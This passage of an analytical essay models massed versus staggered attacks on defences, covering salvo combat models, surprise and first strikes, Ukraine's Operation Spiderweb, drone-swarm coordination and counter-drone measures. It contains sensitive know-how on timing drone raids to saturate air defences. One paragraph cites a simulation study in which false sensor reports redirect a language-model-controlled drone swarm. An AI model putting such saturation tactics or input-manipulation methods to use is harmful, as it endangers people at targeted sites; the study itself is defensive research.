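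Attackers learn as well. Suppose the first attack succeeds with probability 0.1, and the attacker learns enough from it to raise the probability to 0.3 for each later attack. Ten attacks in sequence then yield an average of 0.1 + 9 × 0.3, or 2.8, successes. Ten at once yield an average of one, because they all repeat the same mistake. The suspected antenna flaw in the Gerans of spring 2024, for example, would have spoilt a single massed attack, but in a long campaign engineers could look for the cause.

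If both sides learn, a mixed schedule does best. The table shows the expected number of successes in ten attacks when the defender has a 50% chance of learning from each attack.

| Schedule | Only the defender learns | Only the attacker learns | Both learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten together | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One at a time | 1.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| One, then nine together | 1.9 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

When both sides learn, an attacker who makes one trial attack before a massed attack gains most of the knowledge, while the defender has only one chance to learn. In this example, the trial is worthwhile unless it alerts the defender more than 80 per cent of the time. This assumes that a trial must be a real attack. An attacker who can test a weapon at home, or study the defence without touching it, can gain this knowledge without the risk of alerting the defender.

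A defence also takes longer to learn from an attack than to engage its next target. A gun crew may need 15 seconds between targets, while a defence ministry may need months to change how it guards its bases. Attacks an hour apart are therefore staggered for the gun crew, but may still be too close together for the defender to learn from one before the next. The mass raids off Okinawa, by contrast, stretched over eleven weeks, long enough for the U.S. Navy to reinforce its radar pickets.

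### Firing before the other side can reply

Surprise can also let one side strike before the other has fired. The basic salvo model leaves this out because it assumes that both fleets fire at the same moment. *The Salvo Combat Model with a Sequential Exchange of Fire* (Armstrong, 2013) models one fleet firing first and only the other fleet's survivors firing back.

In his example, four Blue ships meet five Red ones. Every ship fires four well-aimed missiles, stops two, and can take three hits. If Blue fires first, Red stops ten of its 16 missiles, and the other six remove two Red ships. The three remaining Red ships then fire 12 missiles. Blue stops eight, and the other four remove 1.33 Blue ships. If both sides had fired together, Red's 20 missiles would have scored 12 hits and removed all four Blue ships. By Armstrong's measure, which compares the fraction of its ships that each side loses,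 a ship that fires first is worth 1.74 ships that fire second.

He then adds chance to his equations, checks them against a computer simulation of 81 hypothetical battles, and applies them to the Battle of the Coral Sea. On 8 May 1942, two American and two Japanese aircraft carriers attacked each other at almost the same time. The table shows the model's Japanese carrier losses minus its American ones. Damaged carriers count as fractions, and a positive number favours the Americans.

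| American carriers | Both strike together | Americans strike first | Americans strike second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −0.38 | +1.27 | −1.72 |
| 3 | +0.41 | +1.98 | −0.56 |
| 4 | +0.71 | +2.00 | +0.59 |

Striking first would have moved the Americans from −0.38 to +1.27 with the two carriers they had. Adding a third carrier without striking first would have moved them only to +0.41, so the first strike would have helped about twice as much as the extra carrier. Striking first would have helped a single carrier hardly at all, because it lacked the aircraft to cripple two opponents before they replied.

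That exception matters for timing, because a first strike helps the attacker when it is heavy enough to remove much of the reply. In the four-against-five example, if only two of the Blue ships fired first, their eight missiles would not penetrate Red's defence, which can stop ten, and Red would reply at full strength.

Armstrong's result is a counterfactual from a simple model, though the model's estimates for the actual battle (1.82 American carriers disabled and 1.44 Japanese) are close to what happened. The result probably understates the value of surprise, because defending fighters in the model perform as well against a first strike as against an expected one. The whole gain comes from enemy aircraft that never take off, so the result applies only to targets that can hit back, such as a bomber base but not a power station.

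### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with small drones launched from trucks parked nearby. Ukraine's Security Service, the SBU, had spent more than a year and a half preparing the attack, which it called Operation Spiderweb. According to Scientific American, the drivers did not know what they were carrying, and 117 quadcopters launched from wooden sheds whose roofs lifted. Operators in Ukraine flew the drones remotely, and software took over if the signal failed, so the drones were autonomous only part of the time.

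TRT World's *Over 40 Russian strategic bomber jets hit in ‘large-scale' Ukrainian attack* reports the SBU's statement that the drones struck four airfields at once. One of them, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,300 kilometres from Ukraine. Russia's Defence Ministry reported attacks on airfields in five regions.

The bases were too far apart to defend one another, so shared guns cannot explain why Ukraine struck them together. Each base faced an average of between 23 and 29 drones, which may have overloaded the local guards. None of the guards knew the method beforehand, but the governor of Irkutsk revealed it the same day by announcing that the drones had come from a truck. If Ukraine had attacked one base a week, guards at the other bases would probably have started searching trucks within days of the first attack.

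Estimates of the damage differ widely.

| Source | Aircraft hit | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| SBU, straight after the attack | 41 | no separate figure |
| President Zelensky, 4 June | 41 | about half |
| NATO official, 4 June | 40 | at least 10 to 13 |
| US officials, by 5 June | about 20 | 10 or 11 |

Meduza (2025) reports the first three estimates. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* (2025) reports the American one, citing officials who spoke to Reuters. Russia's Defence Ministry claimed to have repelled every strike but acknowledged that several aircraft had caught fire. The two Western estimates differ by a factor of two on the number of aircraft hit but are close on the number destroyed, so about a dozen destroyed is the safest figure.

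Air Data News notes that nobody has independently verified two other Ukrainian claims, of $7 billion in damage and hits on 34 per cent of Russia's cruise-missile carriers. If 41 aircraft were 34 per cent of the fleet, the fleet had about 120, and losing 10 to 13 removed roughly a tenth of it. That is much less than the claimed 34 per cent, but the loss will last if Russia cannot easily replace the aircraft.

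Armstrong's argument applies here to some extent. According to the NATO official, the destroyed bombers had fired over 3,000 cruise missiles at Ukraine since the war began. Destroying them reduced the reply but did not prevent it, because most of the fleet survived.

If the risk of discovery is the same every month, a secret like this has at least an even chance of lasting eighteen months only if that risk is below about 4 per cent a month. Ukraine's success doesn't show that the risk was that low, because operations that the other side discovers during preparation rarely become famous. A list of celebrated surprises therefore makes long preparation look safer than it is.

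### Whether a repeat could have worked

Russia had begun to protect its bombers before Spiderweb. UNIAN's *На фоне ударов Украины РФ начала строить огромные укрытия для Ту-160*, citing the defence website TWZ, reports that a satellite image of 20 June 2026 shows at least 17 bomber-sized shelters under construction at the Engels air base. Work had started in April 2025, after long-range drones attacked the base in January and March. Earlier measures at Russian bases included blast walls between aircraft, retired aircraft as decoys, tyres laid on top of the bombers and silhouettes painted on the concrete. The TWZ writer thought the tyres, decoys and silhouettes gave no real physical protection, but that even fairly weak shelters could stop small drones and hide whether an aircraft was inside.

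Spiderweb did not target Engels, so the shelters there show Russia learning from the earlier, more conventional attacks. It learned slowly, since the work was still unfinished after 14 months. RFE/RL's *The Coverup* uses satellite images to show how Russia has reshaped air bases across the country and in Crimea. *Ukraine’s Strikes Put Russia’s Strategic Bomber Fleet on the Run*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, credits Spiderweb and later strikes with forcing Russia to relocate its bombers.

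These responses take different amounts of time. Guards can search trucks within hours of the first report, and crews can fly bombers to other bases within days, but building shelters for a whole fleet takes years. A second attack by the same method a month later would have faced alert guards, but many of the aircraft would still have been in the open, exposed to any drones that reached them.

*Ukrainian Drone Strikes On Parked Russian Aircraft Seen In “Greatest Hits” Video* (Newdick, 2026) reports an SBU claim to have struck at least 15 aircraft on Russian airfields during 2025. According to iefimerida's *Τα drones της Ουκρανίας κατέστρεψαν 15 στρατιωτικά αεροσκάφη του Πούτιν*, those attacks came after Spiderweb, on unclear dates and at five airfields, and hit eleven fighters and other combat jets, three helicopters and one transport plane. Parked aircraft thus remained vulnerable even after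 Russia had learned from the 1 June attack. But the list includes no strategic bombers, and the total for several months is below the lowest estimate of aircraft hit on 1 June.

This suggests that an exact repeat against the bombers would have done much less damage, though Ukraine may have chosen other targets. It could still attack in ways that did not depend on a hidden launch, and by mid-2026 it was sending massed raids against Moscow in daylight.

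The original method might still work against a different country. TechRadar's *One year ago, Ukraine launched Operation Spiderweb* (2026) argues that it would work around the world, because most defences are directed outwards. The same article describes the United States investing in hardened shelters and counter-drone systems. Defenders can learn from attacks on others, so a spectacular success makes the method somewhat less surprising, even for opponents the attacker has not yet fought.

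### Warning signs

Preparing many agents for one moment gives the defender more to notice than preparing one. Suppose each agent the attacker moves into place has a 0.95 chance of escaping notice, and the discovery of any one ruins the whole operation. With n agents, the attack goes ahead with probability 0.95^n, so the expected number that take part is n × 0.95^n. This peaks at about 7.2 with 19 or 20 agents, when the operation has less than a 40 per cent chance of going ahead. With 40 agents, the expected number falls to 5.1. An attacker who uses each agent as soon as it is ready risks only one at a time.

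The calculation assumes that a defender who notices something acts on it. Betts (1982) argues in *Surprise Attack*, from mid-twentieth-century wars, that political leaders usually had warning but did not believe it. Stalin had abundant evidence of German plans in 1941 but thought he could avert an attack by avoiding defensive measures that might look provocative.

Wirtz (2024), in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*, finds the same pattern in the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. Israeli intelligence reportedly had a copy of the plan at least a year earlier. In July 2023 an analyst reported that Hamas was training for parts of it, and border monitors kept reporting rehearsals. Days before the attack, Israeli intelligence still judged that Hamas could breach the border barrier in only a few places. About 4,000 attackers then crossed it in around 30 places.

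Wirtz explains this with the strategist Michael Handel's paradox that the riskier an operation looks, the less seriously the victim takes warnings of it, and the less risky it becomes. Israeli officials accepted that the reports were accurate, but dismissed the plan because they imagined it being carried out against an alert army, which would have defeated it. Scale can therefore help the attacker even though it leaves more traces, because a plan to strike everywhere at once seems too ambitious to be real.

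Better surveillance does not necessarily prevent surprise. According to an analysis published by the Modern War Institute, October 2023 and Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 were probably cases of misperception, and collecting more information often fails to improve judgement. This fits Axelrod's suggestion about observation. But the cases are a biased sample, because analysts study surprises that succeeded, and a massed attack that the defender detected and prevented may leave no public record.

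### When a successful surprise backfires

A surprise attack can go as planned on the first day and still leave the attacker worse off. *Backfire* (Helfstein, 2011) compares centrally planned surprise attacks by states between 1950 and 1990. The attackers usually caught their opponents unprepared but rarely achieved their strategic aims. The attacks did not deter the victims from fighting or make the wars less deadly, and the most damaging attacks preceded particularly bloody conflicts.

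Helfstein's preferred explanation comes from prospect theory, a psychological theory that people who have just suffered a loss accept gambles they would otherwise refuse. A government that has lost much of its air force in a morning may fight on at poor odds to recover what it had. Wirtz describes a similar sequence in Gaza, where surprise temporarily kept the stronger Israeli army out of the fight, but Hamas faced its full strength as the surprise wore off.

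The comparison cannot show that damage in the opening attack caused the later bloodshed. States that expect a major war have reason to begin it with their heaviest attack, so both may have the same cause. The pattern also may not apply to surprise attacks in the middle of a war. When Ukraine launched Spiderweb, Russia had been bombing Ukrainian cities for more than three years, and less restraint remained.

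If the effect is real, it changes the calculation about learning. In the ten-attack example, a simultaneous attack yields three successes and a sequence yields one. Suppose the shock of the simultaneous attack provokes retaliation that sets the attacker back by the value of 2.5 successes, while the smaller attacks provoke nothing extra. The simultaneous attack then has a net value of 0.5 successes, half that of the sequence, but a count of leakers would leave out the retaliation.

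### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

If each side knows that the other could gain by striking without warning, each has a motive to strike early. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether this motive could lead two rational opponents into war. The version in Schelling (1980) begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

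Schelling gives peace a value of 1 to each side. A side that attacks by surprise gets h, its victim gets −h, and both get 0 if they attack together. As long as h is less than 1, neither side wants war for its own sake. He then supposes that each side has some fixed probability P of attacking anyway, through irrationality, error or a preference that the other has misjudged. For a side facing that risk, the two choices are worth:

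waiting: (1 − P) − Ph

attacking: (1 − P)h

Attacking is better when P is greater than 1 − h. If a surprise attack is worth half as much as peace (h = 0.5), a side has reason to strike first only if it thinks the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to attack. If h is 0.9, a probability just above 10 per cent is enough. Weapons that make a massed first strike more effective raise h, so a government that wants peace would start a war at a lower level of suspicion.

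The fears do not multiply between fully rational players who know each other's P, although Schelling had expected each round of "he thinks we think" to add to the danger. If P is below the limit on both sides, each can see that the other has no reason to strike. If P is above the limit for either side, both attack at once, because the other side can see the attack coming.

The same multiplier appears when warning systems are imperfect. A system that needs less evidence before it reports an attack will miss fewer real attacks but raise more false alarms, for example by mistaking seagulls for bombers. A government that becomes more afraid accepts more false alarms and so becomes more likely to attack by mistake. This gives the other government reason to accept more false alarms too. In a simple invented example, each side's chance of a mistaken attack is 2 per cent plus a fraction b of the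 other's chance. Both chances settle at 0.02/(1 − b), which is 4 per cent when b is 0.5 and 20 per cent when b is 0.9. If b reaches 1, they keep rising.

Schelling's argument fits Russia and Ukraine poorly, because they were already at war and peace was not an immediate choice. It applies better to opponents who are still at peace, or who are fighting but hold back their most destructive weapons. Spiderweb is relevant to the second case because bne IntelliNews describes the bombers as part of Russia's nuclear forces. A state that fears losing such forces to hidden drones has more reason to use those forces early or keep them ready for immediate use.

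The same equations also suggest a remedy. If an attempted surprise attack achieves surprise with probability Q, its value falls from h to Qh, and the limit on P rises to 1 − Qh. With h at 0.9 and Q at 0.5, the limit rises from 10 to 55 per cent. Better warning raises the limit by lowering Q, and shelters and dispersal raise it by lowering h. Schelling concludes that a side may even gain by visibly reducing its own ability to surprise the enemy, or by paying to improve the enemy's warning system. Axelrod similarly suggests that treaties have both sides withdraw or disarm in stages that keep the stakes roughly even, so that neither reaches a point where it would gain by breaking the agreement by surprise.

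## Coordination: what arriving together requires and how it fails

An attacker gains from saturation or surprise only if the agents arrive together. To overload a gun crew, they may have to arrive within a minute of one another, but to surprise several bases, as in Operation Spiderweb, they only have to arrive before the alarm spreads.

### Three degrees of coordination

The simplest method is to fix the arrival times before launch. Each agent needs a clock, a way to find its position and a predictable speed. The agents exchange no messages, so jamming their radio links has no effect. Jamming their navigation can make them late or lost, but nobody can correct the plan once they have left. If one falls behind, the others do not wait, and if the first arrivals destroy the target, the rest still fly to it. Bomber Command's timetable for Cologne worked this way.

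A person or central computer can instead direct the agents during the attack. The controller can respond to delays and losses, but only while messages get through in both directions. *Swarming and the future of conflict* (Arquilla and Ronfeldt, RAND, 2000) describes how Admiral Dönitz controlled Germany's submarines in the Second World War. The submarines patrolled far apart and gathered on his orders when one of them found a convoy. The Allies learned to read the radio messages used to coordinate these attacks, and to locate the submarines by taking bearings on their signals. Arquilla and Ronfeldt credit these two methods, more than air patrols, with winning the Battle of the Atlantic.

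A human controller can also be a bottleneck. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system that already carries cargo at the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and software plans the group's routes to avoid collisions. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation. The operator takes manual control only in the final minutes, switching from one drone to the next. In an attack controlled this way, the operator would be a kind of engagement channel, handling one drone at a time. If the last stage took two minutes per drone, eight drones would need 16 minutes and would arrive as a stream, even if they had flown close together until then.

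A central computer could avoid that delay, but false information given to it can misdirect the whole group. In *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms*, Homaei, Emami and colleagues (2026) simulated civilian drones that collect data from ground sensors on a schedule set by a language model. They found that false sensor reports could redirect the group even though nobody had tampered with the drones or the model.

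Agents that adjust to one another don't depend on a single controller surviving, but they need compatible software and some way to observe or contact their neighbours. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an *Economist* article carried by The Straits Times, explains how Russia's V2U attack drones coordinate by sight. Wings of different colours mark each drone's place in a queue. A red drone might take the most important target and an orange one the next, but if the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over that target. A drone that loses sight of its predecessor may jump the queue and lead its followers to do the same, so one local error can spread through the group.

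Groups that coordinate by radio have a different problem, because message traffic can grow faster than the number of drones. If every drone exchanges messages with every other, three drones form three pairs, 25 form 300 and 100 form 4,950. Drones can reduce the traffic by contacting only their neighbours, but information then takes longer to reach the whole group. Cherevko (2025), in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that drones running Ukrainian swarm software once exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network.

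An attack can continue after the agents lose their communication links if each has a fallback plan. But the group can no longer reassign targets after losses, and several agents may strike the same one. According to Mediafax's *Noul război*, Lockheed Martin says a group of defensive drones kept formation in a September 2026 trial when some briefly lost contact. This is a manufacturer's account of a demonstration, and a short interruption is much easier to survive than a long one.

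### Dispersed launch, concentrated arrival

Agents can arrive together without starting together. Arquilla and Ronfeldt built a theory of warfare on this distinction. In what they call "sustainable pulsing", small units wait far apart, converge to strike from all directions, and then scatter again so that they are harder to hit before the next strike. Each pulse is a simultaneous attack, but the series of pulses is staggered, so the units can overload a defence during each strike and wear it down over the campaign.

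They use "swarming" to mean this pattern of movement, whoever controls it. Dönitz's submarines were swarming by that definition, but would not be a swarm in the sense used here because they took orders from one man. Edwards (2004) likewise defines swarming as a convergent attack by several units from multiple directions and studies 23 cases, from Scythian horse archers to the fighting in Baghdad in 2003.

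These histories show that dispersed forces can converge, but they are weak evidence that doing so wins wars, because the researchers chose only cases in which swarming occurred and so had no others for comparison. Arquilla and Ronfeldt also define swarming very broadly, including both kamikaze attacks and the protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle. They find only one campaign in the major wars of the twentieth century that swarming decided, the Battle of Britain, and there the defenders swarmed. Arquilla and Ronfeldt are firmer about what swarming requires, calling secure flows of information a necessary condition.

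In an example from Cowden's salvo analysis, two fleets of six ships fight, and one splits into halves that sail apart. If the halves fire so that all 48 of their missiles arrive together, they put 4.55 enemy ships out of action, as an undivided fleet would. Neither half can penetrate the enemy's defence by itself. If the enemy catches one half alone, it fires 48 missiles at three ships that can stop only 18 between them. The other 30 hit, which is enough to disable 11 ships, so all three are lost.

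Dispersal helps in only one of Cowden's cases. In that case, the enemy finds one half of the fleet and fires everything at it, but both halves still strike together. The divided fleet loses three ships instead of 4.55 and does the same damage as before. Cowden attributes this advantage to the enemy's failure to find the other half. He calls the ability to coordinate a strike the "single point of failure" of a dispersed force, and he notes that poor training can break it just as jamming can.

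### When the timing slips

Agents fail to arrive together only when their timing errors differ. A headwind that delays all of them by ten minutes still leaves them together. But agents launched from different places fly different distances through different weather, which makes a common arrival time harder to keep. Small speed errors also cause longer delays on long flights. On a ten-hour flight, an agent that averages 1 per cent below its planned speed arrives about six minutes late.

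When forty attackers reach the invented defence with four engagement channels at the same moment and spend 60 seconds within reach, about 27 get through. If their arrivals are spread evenly from half a minute early to half a minute late, the defence has almost twice as long to shoot and can engage 29 of them, so about 17 get through. If they arrive up to a minute early or late, it can engage every one at least once, and no more than eight get through on average.

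Real errors would not be evenly spread, so some attackers would still arrive in clusters and a few more would get through than these figures suggest. Even so, timing errors of a minute either way would reduce this attacker's expected leakers by more than two-thirds. Errors of that size would make little difference against a defence with a ten-minute window.

### When one fault stops everyone

A single fault in software, a map or a control link that agents share can stop many of them at once. This is called a common-mode failure.

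In the independent baseline, twenty agents with a 0.1 chance each produce two leakers on average and have an 88 per cent chance of producing at least one. Suppose instead that a shared fault stops all twenty half the time, and that each has a 0.2 chance when the fault does not occur. The average is 0.5 × 20 × 0.2, which is again two. The chance of at least one leaker is now:

0.5 × (1 − 0.8^20) ≈ 0.49

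The attacker gets nothing about half the time but does better than before the rest of the time. The chance of four or more leakers rises from 13 to 29 per cent. A shared fault therefore hurts an attacker who needs one hit but helps one who needs four.

Spreading the attack over several nights helps if the fault occurs independently each night, as it might with bad weather or a broken link. The table assumes this independence and a 50% chance of the fault each night. Every row averages two leakers.

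| Schedule | Chance of at least one leaker | Chance of four or more |
|---|---|---|
| All twenty on one night | 49% | 29% |
| Ten on each of two nights | 69% | 21% |
| Five on each of four nights | 81% | 17% |
| One on each of twenty nights | 88% | 13% |

A flaw in shared software would last until someone repaired it, so spacing out the attack would help only if the attacker recognised the flaw between waves, which may be difficult. If the first five agents all fail, the probability that the flaw is present rises only from 50 to 75 per cent, because five agents without the flaw would all fail about a third of the time.

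Armstrong (2011), in *A Verification Study of the Stochastic Salvo Combat Model*, treats shared causes in the same way. He writes r for the chance that no shared cause spoils the salvo and q for each missile's chance of success in that case. The variance in the number of successes among n missiles is then:

nqr × (1 − q + nq − nqr)

In the example above, r is 0.5 and q is 0.2, so the variance is 5.6, compared with 1.8 for independent agents. The correlation between any two agents is only 0.11, but even a correlation this weak can make the result for the whole group much less predictable.

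Armstrong compared his salvo model with a computer simulation of 486 scenarios, each fought 50,000 times. The two agreed closely when the missiles were independent. When he gave the attacking missiles correlations of 0.2 and 0.4, the model underestimated average losses by only about 4 per cent but their standard deviation by about 29 per cent. After he adjusted the model for the extra variance, it overestimated the standard deviation by about 17 per cent, because correlation also changes the shape of the distribution. The study tests the model only against a simulation, so it cannot show how strongly real missiles are correlated.

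He also proves that correlation can raise or lower expected damage. Expected damage rises when a salvo is normally too weak to penetrate the defence, because an occasional very good result gets through. It falls when the salvo is normally more than strong enough to destroy everything, because a very good result adds nothing and a bad one saves the target.

### What staggering spares the attacker

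Agents that arrive separately do not need to know where the others are. One operator can guide them in turn, one launcher can fire many of them, and a late agent does not disrupt the others' attacks. Staggered attacks are also easier to plan. RUSI notes that software letting one team direct tens of long-range drones shortens the planning of large salvos, which suggests that planning them is a burden without it.

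Staggering also suits an attacker whose factory makes weapons at a steady rate. If it makes ten drones a day, a salvo of 300 takes a month to collect, and the average drone waits about two weeks. The enemy can attack the drones while they are stored. If they are all in one place and the enemy has a 1 per cent chance each day of destroying it, the attacker would lose an average of about 40 of the 300 before launch.

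Whether it is worth waiting to build up a salvo depends on how the defence works. Suppose no drones are lost in storage and the defence can stop 200 a night. If 300 are launched together, 100 get through, but if they are launched ten a night, none do. If the defence instead stops 90 per cent of whatever arrives, 30 get through either way, and the drones launched nightly do their damage sooner.

### What groups of drones could do by 2026

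Autonomous weapons that adjust to one another could correct their timing and replace lost members without waiting for an operator. The clearest reports of combat use involve small groups. According to Cherevko, a Ukrainian officer said in 2025 that his unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, typically with three drones. Other units had flown up to eight together, and the company had tested the software with 25. A person marked the search area and ordered the attack. The software then determined which drone struck first and when each released its bombs, and it adjusted the plan if a battery ran low.

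The officer uses the system, but the description of what the software decides comes mainly from Swarmer's chief executive. Accounts also differ on who picks the target. Cherevko says a scout drone identifies it, while Alex Fink, who heads the company in the United States, told AFP that people choose targets because the technology cannot yet be trusted with that choice. Kyiv Post's *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?*, which includes Fink's interview, also reports that in one mode human pilots take over for the attack.

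Companies and officials disagree about how advanced swarm technology is. Fink and Westlake (2026) state in *NATO Drones* that Ukraine already uses swarm systems, but Fink's company sells them. The deputy commander of Ukraine's armed forces told AFP that the projects were growing but not large-scale, and the head of the defence ministry's AI centre said that swarms were still in testing. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs a rival firm selling its own approach to autonomy, called them "totally overhyped". In *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, Kryzhanivska (2026), an independent analyst who interviewed Swarmer, saw clear progress but found nobody willing to predict when the change would fully arrive.

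Other systems, such as Pasika from the Ukrainian firm Sine Engineering, leave similar choices to people. Pasika's drones fly to an area by themselves and circle, communicating by radio, until an operator assigns them targets. Auterion, an American company, says its Nemyx software goes further and gives a lost drone's target to another drone. In January 2026, the US government released a video of several drones using Nemyx to hit targets in quick succession, but The Straits Times says only that Ukraine may already be using this capability.

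Accounts of British trials are more detailed, but they come from the organisations that built the system. Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory, reported in September 2026 that the army had experimented with a group of eight drones for eight weeks. izvestia.kiev.ua's *Україна допомогла Британії створити перший бойовий рій дронів на штучному інтелекті*, relaying *The Telegraph*, describes an earlier demonstration with eight drones. Two scouted ahead while the others tracked targets representing an armoured column. A human operator then authorised a simulated strike.

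Claims from the United States are harder to assess. Shield AI announced that its software had flown semi-autonomous combat aircraft as a group on 26 October 2026, but did not say how many took part, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. HuffPost Greece's *Φονικά σμήνη ιπτάμενων ρομπότ* reports a company executive's claim that its software had raised the success rate of attack drones in Ukraine from one in ten to ten in ten. No independent count supports that figure. Even if it is right, better guidance in each drone could explain the improvement without coordination between them.

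These numbers are consistent with RUSI's judgement in July 2026 that nobody had used swarms on a meaningful scale in Ukraine. A hundred missions with three drones each come to about 300 flights, less than a sixth of the number of long-range drones that Russia launched in one week of November 2026. The mission count covers only one unit up to September 2025, and Ukrainian officials say there is much they cannot disclose, so actual use may be considerably greater. It is now possible to control 100 drones, although a 2007 study cited by RUSI concluded that a force could reliably control no more than five vehicles even with perfect autonomous systems.

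Some Ukrainian analysts cited by *The Economist* in March 2026 expected mature swarms of tens of drones to take another two or three years, largely because the radio networks connecting them are hard to enlarge. An attacker can launch large raids without such networks. The United States sent its LUCAS attack drones against Iran in large numbers in 2026, before it had equipped them with swarming software.

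## How defences are changed to meet massed attacks

Large numbers of pre-programmed drones can already saturate a defence, so defenders have reason to prepare before true swarms become common. The hypothetical defence with four engagement channels, which lets about 27 of forty attackers through when they arrive together, can be used to compare how much each change would help.

| Change to the defence | Engagements possible | Leakers from forty arriving together |
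|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 27 |
| More interceptors in stock | 16 | 27 |
| Success per shot of 0.9 instead of 0.8 | 16 | 26 |
| Eight channels instead of four | 32 | 14 |
| Window of 120 seconds instead of 60 | 32 | 14 |
| Engagements of 7.5 seconds instead of 15 | 32 | 14 |
| Eight channels and a 120-second window | 64 | fewer than 1 |

Better accuracy hardly helps, because the crews never fire at 24 of the 27 attackers that get through. Doubling both the channels and the window helps far more than doubling either alone, because the crews can then fire once at each of the 40 attackers and still have time for 24 more shots at the survivors.

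### More channels, a longer window and deeper stocks

Extra guns add channels, which helps until attackers queue at another step, such as identification. Interceptor drones that steer themselves can avoid part of this problem. Each is its own channel, so the defence can engage as many attackers at once as it has interceptors ready to launch. If it launches 40 interceptors at 40 attackers and half the interceptors hit, 20 attackers get through, compared with 27 for the four more accurate channels. But if a pilot has to steer each interceptor, the number of pilots limits how many attackers the defence can engage at once.

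To have the same amount of time to fire at a faster attacker, the defence must engage it from farther away. A drone flying at 50 metres per second covers the last three kilometres in 60 seconds, while one flying at 150 metres per second takes 20, which leaves each channel time for a single engagement. To get the 60 seconds back, the defence would have to engage the faster drone from nine kilometres away, and a circle of that radius covers nine times the area. Detecting drones beyond the range of the weapons gives the crew more time to identify them and share out targets, but it doesn't add engagements unless one of those steps was causing the delay.

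A forward layer gives the defence more time to engage attackers by starting the fight farther out. American carrier fighters in 1944 and 1945 shot down about 60 per cent of each small raid they intercepted. If a forward layer did as well here, about 16 of the forty attackers would reach the four channels, and three or four would get through. But the layer has to cover a longer line, and its outposts may have to fight alone, as the radar pickets off Okinawa did.

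Cheap interceptors mainly protect a defence against running out. If ten drones attack every day for a month, 100 expensive interceptors, each with a 0.8 chance of stopping a drone, will stop at most 80 of the 300 on average. A stock of 600 cheap ones with a 0.5 chance, fired two at a time, will stop an average of 225. But if the four channels used the cheap interceptors against forty drones arriving together, they would stop an average of only eight instead of 12.8. Cheap, less accurate interceptors therefore help against a mass attack only if they also add channels.

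### Less to lose

A defender can also reduce the damage done by weapons that get through. In Hughes's salvo model, shelters raise the number of hits needed to destroy a target. Suppose a defence can stop 20 missiles per salvo and each building takes four hits to destroy. The table compares doubling the defence's capacity to 40 missiles per salvo with strengthening the buildings so that each takes eight hits to destroy.

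| Missiles in the salvo | Buildings lost with no change | With twice the interceptions | With twice the hits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 60 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 20 | 15 | 10 |

Extra interceptions save more than shelters until the salvo reaches three times the original capacity. Beyond that, shelters save more because they reduce the effect of every hit, however many missiles arrive.

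Dispersal limits the worst result but can weaken the defence of each site. Suppose the defender spreads its property over four distant sites and gives each site one of the four channels. If ten drones attack one site together, about seven get through, whereas the undivided defence would let through fewer than one. If forty attack one site, 37 get through instead of 27, but three-quarters of the property is out of danger. Dispersal therefore works better against a large raid than a small one, unless the defender can fully protect every site.

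Repair crews can also become saturated. If one night's attack damages ten transformers and two crews need five days for each, the last pair returns to service after 25 days and the grid loses 150 transformer-days. If the same ten hits come one at a time, three days apart, the crews keep up and the grid loses only 50. Spare parts that cut each repair to one day would reduce the loss from the massed attack to 30 transformer-days, which is still three times the ten lost in the staggered attack.

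### Weapons that affect an area

Lasers, like cheap interceptors, help more against exhaustion than against saturation. They use electricity instead of munitions, but a laser that needs five seconds per drone can stop no more than 12 in a minute. In *Uncertainty-Aware Performance Modeling of High-Power Microwave Counter-UAV Engagements*, Khalil, Wang and Choi (2025) class lasers with guns and missiles as weapons that engage one target after another, and add that bad weather weakens lasers.

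A high-power microwave weapon sends out short, intense pulses of radio energy that can disrupt or destroy the electronics of every drone in its beam at once. In Khalil and colleagues' baseline case, the beam is about 84 metres wide at one kilometre. A wider beam covers more drones but gives each less energy. Distance matters even more, because a drone twice as far away receives a quarter of the energy.

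The model predicts that each pulse has at least a 40 per cent chance of working against a vulnerable drone, and that the chance that at least one works exceeds 99 per cent within about a tenth of a second. For a drone that can withstand ten times as much energy, the chance per pulse falls to about 0.02 per cent. Firing 1,000 pulses in a second then gives only about a 20 per cent chance that at least one works.

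Even the 20 per cent figure depends on each pulse being an independent attempt. But a drone that survives one pulse because its electronics are well shielded will probably survive the next. Khalil and colleagues checked their equations against computer simulations, but the simulations used the same assumptions, so the agreement confirms the mathematics but is little evidence about real drones. They also cite demonstrations of two American systems, the Air Force's THOR and Raytheon's PHASER, as proof that microwaves work against swarms. Testing the model against such a demonstration would require independent data on how many drones were stopped, how far away they were and how well they were shielded.

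If microwaves work as intended, drones that fly close together become easier to stop. Suppose the defence adds to its four channels a microwave weapon that can cover one direction during the minute and disables 80 per cent of the drones in its beam. If all forty attackers fly in one tight group, the weapon stops 32, the guns can shoot twice at each of the remaining eight, and fewer than one gets through on average. If the forty arrive at the same moment from four directions, the weapon stops only eight, and about 19 get through. Simultaneous arrival still helps the attacker by overloading the guns, but the drones no longer benefit from flying in a tight group.

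Jamming can also stop many drones at once without using up interceptors. But blocking the operator's link does not affect a drone that needs no operator, and Mutzari, Deb and colleagues (2025) point out in *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* that blocking satellite signals does not stop a drone that navigates by camera or radar. Whether jamming puts a massed attack at a disadvantage therefore depends on how many of the drones rely on the same signal. In a city, jamming may also cut off mobile phones.

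### Choosing which attacker to stop

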